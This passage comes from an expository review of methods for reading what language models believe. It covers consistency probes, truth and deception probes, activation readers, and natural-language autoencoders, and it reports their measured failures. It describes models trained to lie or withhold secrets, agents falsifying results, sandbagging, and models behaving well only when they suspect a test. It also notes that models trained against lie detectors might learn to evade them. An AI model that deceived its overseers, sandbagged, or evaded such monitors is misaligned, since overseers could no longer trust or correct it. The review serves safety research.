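| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that this loss rewards extreme answers regardless of the model's degree of belief. If a model held the heater belief from the first section, 73% against 27%, training would push the probe towards 99% against 1%. CCS can therefore recover at most which answer the model favours, and an operator relying on the probe would see no reason to wait for the thermometer reading.

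Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review was positive. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the test material. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS uses no labels, so it doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

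For an operator, it matters more whether the probe stays accurate when the model answers incorrectly. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes from a single model.

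### Other features that satisfy the same loss

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, because the two outputs add up to one and the smaller is 0. The loss doesn't distinguish this feature from truth, so which one the probe learns depends on which is easiest to find in the activations.

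Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS probes did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained information about the review, but it was less prominent than the random word.

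In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was as clear. This result is close to the human simulator in the vault, since the probe tracks what a character thinks. In another test, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it differed from the right answer.

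*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the assumption behind these failures. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final word, and relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. Sometimes even the removal fails. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA-30B, using simple factual statements and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It gave statements without the word an average score of 0.97 and negated statements 0.04, although only about half of each kind were true.

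### Truth directions from labelled statements

Labels remove this ambiguity as long as people know which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and tested a very simple probe. They averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

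The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along θ. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on one subject worked on others. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

A language model estimates which text is likely, so a probe meant to detect truth might detect likelihood instead. Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these, so the truth probes must have used something more than likelihood.

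They also tested whether the model uses the direction, by adding θ to the activations for false Spanish translations and subtracting it for true ones. They compared θ with a direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict didn't change, and 1 means it treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse. These results are for LLaMA-2-13B.

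| Training statements | Method | Effect, false to true | Effect, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

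The two methods classify these translations about equally well, so accuracy again doesn't show which direction the network uses, as in Emneby and colleagues' small networks. In the last row, a direction for likely text changed the model's verdicts almost as well as some truth directions did. This may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on plain Spanish translations, but Marks and Tegmark left the question open.

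Negation has been the best-known problem for supervised probes. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, mentioned in the first section, probes trained only on statements without negation about other subjects correctly classified 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts. When the researchers added the un-negated versions of those facts and negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%.

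Accuracy below 50% means that the probes were systematically reading negated statements the wrong way round. A model of activations by Bürger and colleagues, which *Social Priors* (2026) uses for its own truth probe, suggests why. In slightly different notation, it treats the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ(g + n r)

Here μ is the average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in both kinds of statement, while r reverses when a statement is negated. A difference in averages over plain statements gives the direction g + r. In negated statements, truth moves the activations along g − r, so the probe's response is proportional to

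(g + r) · (g − r) = ‖g‖² − ‖r‖²

If r is larger than g, the response is negative and the probe classifies true statements as false. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements in the training data, r cancels out and only g remains. This would explain why negations in the training data helped Marks and Tegmark.

The balance between the two directions also seems to change from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the AUROC of probes, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they almost always scored the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. *Truth is universal* reports a classifier that handles negation and reaches 94% accuracy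 on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Simple negation is therefore no longer a strong objection to truth probes.

### From easy questions to hard ones

An operator wants to use a probe on questions that people can't answer, but has to train it on questions that people can answer. To study this problem, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

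The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob, where the model gives wrong answers. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so a probe could have learned either. They measured the share of the gap it closed between wrong and right answers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUROCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, so the activations still contained the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. Probes in the middle layers recovered the right answer most reliably. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output.

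In the harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions classified the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the average floor of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.87, for an AUROC of about 0.79. The share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on questions about hemispheres, excluding two sets where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful ratio. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions together, the way Burns and colleagues meant it to be used.

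Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which they trained without any wrong answers. It learned the normal pattern of probe readings across all the layers from Alice's easy questions and flagged readings that departed from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector could warn an operator not to trust an answer, but it would not provide the right one.

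These results show that a probe can carry over from easy questions to harder ones, and from true answers to false ones. The vault is a harder case in at least two ways. Mallen and colleagues' models needed the correct answer for Alice, so training favored continuing to compute it. A model that people always reward for convincing mistakes might not compute the correct answer at all. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, while a human simulator would copy a person's entire way of reasoning.

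### Truth, belief and lying

A truth probe should detect whether a statement is true, and a belief probe should detect whether the model takes it to be true. A lie probe should detect when the model asserts something it takes to be false. The table shows what ideal probes would output after someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| What the model takes to be the capital | Its answer | Truth probe | Belief probe | Lie probe |
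|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | True | Taken to be true | No lie |
| Canberra | Sydney | False | Taken to be false | Lie |
| Sydney | Sydney | False | Taken to be true | No lie |

Researchers usually test truth probes on facts that the model gets right, so they can't tell whether a probe detects what is true or what the model believes. Livingstone's operators wanted to read the software's conclusions, even wrong ones, because a wrong conclusion about the ion engine explained what the spacecraft did next. The equivalent for a language model is a belief probe.

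Training could produce a probe that predicts accurately by reversing a model's systematic errors, so its outputs would be correct without matching the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a similar case, in which a man's uncle always gives bad stock tips. By doing the opposite, the nephew makes accurate forecasts that depend entirely on his uncle's advice but differ from what his uncle believes.

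A truth probe may also be detecting some other property that coincides with truth in the test sentences. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent such properties separately. Its probe for falsehoods that people believed in a given era was almost at right angles to the truth probe. But the paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

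Lies are harder to label, because a false answer alone doesn't show whether the model took it to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways a supposed example of deception can be something else. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following instructions without aiming to mislead anyone. Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model takes to be true, so a false answer may be sincere.

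Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. A lie probe doesn't measure this directly either, because a model can deceive someone using only true statements, and false statements don't always deceive, as when an actor says lines in a play.

### Deception probes since 2025

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on activations from pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for individual tokens, whereas the published method averages the token scores across each response. With the threshold corrected,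 the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on the role-playing test.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors on a wider range of lies. Their collection, Liars' Bench, contains 72,863 examples from four language models in seven datasets, which differ in what each lie is about and why the model tells it, according to a *Literature Review* of the work. Cooney and colleagues note that this kind of probe performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between several kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind of lie at once did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist, but the researchers needed examples of each kind to find it. Ordinary truth probes worked much better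 on sycophantic lies in base models, which developers had not yet turned into chat assistants.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they were trained to tell. For prompted lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts to make it lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detection improved with model capability.

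For trained-in lies, the researchers wanted models that demonstrably held the belief they denied. One model treats every user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "allée", the feminine form, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, keeping only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested two kinds of belief in new situations, where the gender belief affected 60% of relevant responses for one base model and 78% for the other.

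The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50. A probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" uses the activations at that reply, whether or not the model admits lying.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
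|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, as its AUROC shows. Its balanced accuracy was near chance partly because Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer fell between the scores for lies and those for honest answers. An operator would have the same difficulty, since setting a better threshold requires known lies from the model in question.

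Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same behaviour about gender, so it seems to miss this style of lie altogether. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained-in lies, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs visible in that reasoning.

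### What false alarms mean in practice

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be a poor alarm. A few honest responses with very high scores have little effect on the AUROC, but an operator must raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, and the probe then misses many lies.

| Probe and test | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at a higher false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on 200 statements, *Social Priors* (medians over 15 models) | 0.96 | 50% | 76% at 5% |
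| Falsification probe on runs by AI agents, *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% at 2% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on role-playing, corrected threshold | Not given | 73.2% | Not given |

*AgentDecept* (2026) looked for falsification by language models using software tools under pressure. If one run in a thousand involved falsification and an operator monitored 100,000 runs at the 1% false-alarm setting, the probe would catch about 19 of the 100 bad runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real. There would probably be even more false alarms, because *AgentDecept* counts them per turn and a run can have many turns. By comparison, Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms in more than 2,000 imaging sessions, although it monitored only 12 components and no real fault occurred in them.

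The falsification probe also read activations from a different model than the one that had acted. The agents in this test were Gemini models, and the researchers replayed their runs through GLM-4.7-Flash to obtain activations. The probe therefore detected that GLM was processing a record of falsification. This can work well for flagging falsification, but it can't show what Gemini took to be true.

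A detector may also depend on something unrelated to honesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect deliberate underperformance, using numerical summaries of models' text instead of the models' activations. The probes caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because they had learned to identify which model wrote the text.

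### Checking a reading when nobody knows the answer

The operator could check the heater by waiting for the thermometer, and a short program computed the true board for Othello-GPT. Mallen and colleagues' hard questions were hard only relative to the training questions, and the researchers had all the answers. But no one outside the predictor knows whether the diamond is in the vault. A direct translator and a human simulator would pass the same tests on every question that people can check, and differ only on the rest. More correct answers on easy questions therefore give limited assurance about the hard ones.

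To check a belief probe, the operator also has to know what the model takes to be true, which can differ from the facts. Cooney and colleagues describe this problem as circular. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief by some other means, so they can only build tests from lies that some other method can detect. Detectors may do worse on lies that no other method can detect.

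An operator could still use a probe as one source of evidence among several. Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or a human expert, as long as it makes different mistakes. If the expert and the probe disagree about the diamond, someone can go and look. This works less well if the probe learned to simulate the expert, because both would then make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues see value in adding independent cameras and sensors for similar reasons, but doubt that these would be enough against a system that searches for plans to defeat them.

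Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can contribute to a wider audit, from a strong hope, that they can support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. One such claim would be that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91.

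Training can also change activations in ways that mislead a probe. *Avoiding AI Deception* raises the possibility that models trained with a lie detector will learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

Even a perfect lie probe would miss some of what a model conceals. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Livingstone reported a failed sensor without anyone asking about it, but an operator would have to suspect a fact that a language model had left out, and write it as a statement, before a probe could score it.

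## Asking a model, or a second model, what it believes

Open questions, such as "What are you leaving out?", need an answer in words. An operator can ask the model itself, or record its activations and ask a second model trained to read them.

### What a model reports about itself

A report is more useful with a degree of confidence attached, like the 73% and 27% in the heater example. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reviews the evidence for ordinary language models. When a large model chooses among listed options, the probabilities it assigns to them are often well calibrated. When it writes its confidence as a number, the number is usually too high unless developers have trained it for this. In one experiment the paper cites, the written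 number gave almost no information about whether an answer was right, although a linear model could predict this from the activations.

A report can also be true without depending on the state it describes. For example, a language model can correctly say that it is a transformer because it learned this in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state before describing it, which excludes cases where the state merely makes the model likely to say a certain word.

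Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could report a state he had planted in them. He recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference was a direction that represented the word's concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it noticed one, and added the direction to its activations while it answered. He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then identified the concept correctly.

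Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

However, a "no" is weak evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, injects a thought in half its trials. If a model misses 80% of injections and never raises a false alarm, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. In one of Lindsey's trials, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.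 Even a successful report would fall short of what an operator needs, because noticing the concept of a valve is easier than reporting that the valve is stuck.

In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. This is good evidence that the report depended on an internal state, but the report was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

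### Models trained to withhold a fact

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to identify the secret.

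In the most effective method, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message. This required no access to activations. Using this method, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. It worked less well for the secret word because training had suppressed that word in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

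Tools for reading activations also helped in most cases, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations may not represent it. This limits any method of reading activations, because they contain only what the model is processing at the time, which is much less than it knows.

These tests were easier than an operator's task in one respect, because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In an earlier draft, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender included no unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret and made the activation tools look unrealistically good. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat.

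### Training a second model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. They added an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, to the start of an ordinary conversation. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, for example about the assistant's tone. The researchers then recorded the target model's activations and inserted them into a copy of the target, the reader model. They trained the reader to answer the questions correctly from the activations, without seeing the conversation as text.

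This data covers a narrow range of questions, and Barez and colleagues list generalisation among the method's challenges. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider mixture. Their reader receives a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, an early layer adds one of the target's activations to the reader's own:

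h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here v is the target's activation and h is the reader's. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the result the same length as h. For example, if v has length 200 and h has length 10, the reader adds one twentieth of v.

The training set had about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive or a statement was true. Most of the examples trained the reader to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones, a task that needs no human labels. Training a reader for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

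Karvonen and colleagues tested their readers on the same three kinds of secret-keeping model. The readers had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secrets did not appear in readable form in the prompts. The readers named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation tool, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three tasks. In a fourth test, the reader helped an auditor identify what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, and did about as well as an existing tool that needed separate tuning for each task.

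These are good results for a method that takes one question, but the reader was still wrong about the secret word almost four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the reader often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. They also found that simpler prompting worked well for at least one everyday task, which was detecting when a model had made something up.

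### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Livingstone 2's explanation function, which never flew, would have let an engineer check each inference behind a diagnosis. When a second model reports what the first believes, its answer comes without a list of inferences to check, and the second model has its own knowledge and can make its own errors.

Suppose the prompt mentions the United States, and an operator asks the reader which currency the target model associates with that country. If the reader answers "the dollar", the activations may have contained that fact, or they may have contained only the words "United States" and the reader may have supplied the rest. The operator already has the prompt and could ask any language model the same question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ask whether readers provide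 any information beyond what the operator could get that way.

The first experiment repeated a standard test of six kinds of general knowledge, including currencies and athletes' sports. A LatentQA-style reader for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the prompt and the question. For Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. In a second experiment, another model reconstructed the prompt from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the reader's for most kinds of fact. High scores on this test are therefore not evidence that a reader recovers the target model's own knowledge.

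Li and colleagues then fine-tuned target models on facts about imaginary people, such as their country and favourite food, and prompted the models with only a person's name. In one version, the facts fitted common associations with the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they also made up the facts. The table averages the results for Llama over six kinds of fact.

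| Facts that the target had learned | Reader with activations | Ordinary model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 4% | 1% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess from the name. Its lead over the text-only model in the first row may come from its training to give short answers, because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens. When it read activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the typical facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

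The researchers also taught the made-up facts to the reader instead of the target. A faithful reader should then have scored zero, but this one gave the made-up answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each kind had at most ten possible values. Even so, an operator would have attributed beliefs to the target that it could not have held.

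### How far the replies answer the objection

Karvonen and colleagues reply that broader training helps. They rebuilt the test with shuffled facts, and accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without reader training to about 14% with the full mixture. A reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the wider mixture made no clear difference for that model. A perfect score may not be possible, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

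The secret-word test is stronger evidence. Each of the 20 target models had a different word, so a reader that ignored the activations would be right at most 5% of the time on average, even if it knew the list. The actual accuracy was 21%, so the answers must have depended on the activations. Readers can therefore recover knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain, but an operator can't tell from a single answer whether the reader has done so. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can outperform reading the transcript only for secrets that were learned in fine-tuning and are absent from the conversation.

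In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested the released readers on other safety tasks. In one test, about half of the answers were too vague to check. In another, they gave a model arithmetic problems that were either complete or missing a figure, and picked out 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in either case. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the reader gave the same verdict whether the problem was complete or missing a figure.

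They also tried the reader on Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model that contains information about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but avoids discussing them. The reader could describe what the model withheld. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript did about as well, and the reader sometimes revealed more when given no activations. Training it as a reader had apparently weakened its own censorship, so its answers drew on information it already contained.

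More encouragingly, when Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the reader detected the change before a language model could detect any difference in the text.

Several later methods try to make readers more reliable:

- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the work between two models. The first turns activations into text, and the second answers questions from that text alone. An operator can inspect the text in between, though the second model may still fill gaps from its own knowledge.
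- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains the target to have activations that are easier to decode. The words that a reader then stated were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary target. This can't help with a model that has already finished training unless its developers are willing to change it.
- *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains readers on text that the target wrote itself and avoids questions that nearby words can answer. It reports modest improvements in both vagueness and false answers.

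More training can also make a reader fail to report some concepts. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, some fine-tuned readers could not name a concept in the activations, even though a linear probe could still find it inside the readers. They were usually confident in their wrong answers.

### How sure an operator can be of an answer

Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of measuring a reader's confidence, using 20 secret words and four readers that were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking the reader to state its confidence as a number was useless. In one example, the secret word was "blue", and a reader reported 100% confidence both in this answer and in a wrong one.

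Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling, worked much better. Confidence is the share of replies that agree with the most common answer. In the "blue" example, it was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Agreement can still mislead an operator if the reader keeps making the same assumption, so the method needs testing on questions with known answers.

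Giving the reader a list of candidates worked best. Software calculates the probability the reader assigns to each listed word, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This was more accurate than free answers for every reader, and more than twice as accurate for one. The result looks like an ambiguity group with probabilities attached, which Livingstone's displays did not provide. But as in the heater example, it will be wrong if the true answer is missing from the list. The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks a reader whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed and averages the results.

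With a list of candidates, the operator is also back to asking questions chosen in advance. With the readers tested so far, open questions are more likely to reveal something unexpected, but answers to closed questions are easier to trust.

### Descriptions without a question

Even a well-chosen question gives the reader a hint. If an operator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the reader can make a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a reader to describe activations without a question. One language model, V, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. Another, R, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

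‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Training doesn't require knowing what the activation represents, because the original activation serves as the correct answer. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This let them check the descriptions without relying on the reader.

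They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned this in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said so in its output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they made the prompts more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tested. They recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations, since a reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

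Another experiment tested whether the model acted on the contents of a description. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This suggests that the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

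The descriptions also contain many false statements. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the general themes of the text Opus 4.6 was reading were plausible, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The paper also tested whether good reconstruction ensures that descriptions are true. Before the main training, developers teach the reader to imitate summaries that Claude writes of what a model might be thinking. The experimenters told Claude to write false summaries instead, and trained a reader for Qwen2.5-7B on them. This reader eventually recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for one that started with honest summaries, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

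One likely reason is that both readers usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word accounts for much of the reconstruction. The experiment used a smaller model and less data than Anthropic did, but it shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't prove that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and to confirm them by another method.

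## Changing what a language model takes to be true

The way to correct a wrong belief in a language model depends on where the model keeps it. Some beliefs concern the present situation, such as whether the user is a child or whether a tool has stopped working. The model forms these from its prompt and carries them in its activations, so they last no longer than the conversation. Other beliefs concern lasting facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. The model learned these in training and stores them in its weights. Livingstone had a similar division between the modes of its components and the rules about how components work. The Deep Space 1 design let ground staff update the modes one at a time.

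Among a model's beliefs about its situation, researchers have paid particular attention to evaluation awareness, the belief that it is being tested. This belief resembles a hardware mode with two values, "test" and "real use". Developers worry that a model might behave well only when it believes it is being tested. If they could set this one variable to "real use" without changing anything else, they could repeat the test and compare the model's behavior.

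### Reading the belief that a test is under way

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained probes on passages of models' written reasoning, labelled by whether they showed awareness of a test. The best probes were right 92.7% to 95.4% of the time in three models. But these probes may only detect words like "hypothetical", which anyone reading the reasoning could spot. An operator needs a probe most when the model writes nothing about a test.

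The second study also steered the models by changing their activations, and this affected test awareness most at layer 62 or 63, close to the output. Little computation remains after these layers for a changed belief to affect, as with edits confined to Othello-GPT's deepest layers, so success there is weaker evidence of a changed belief than success in the middle of a network would be.

### Suppressing the belief in Claude Sonnet 4.5

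Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a more thorough attempt. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and when it did, it rarely misbehaved. The researchers wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on the model's awareness that it might be in a test, including when it didn't mention one.

They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI being tested and the second an AI talking with a user. The direction was the difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt.

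As in the simpler edits to Othello-GPT's board, the researchers then changed the activations by a multiple of the direction, here subtracting it at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output, and left out any transcripts that were still garbled.

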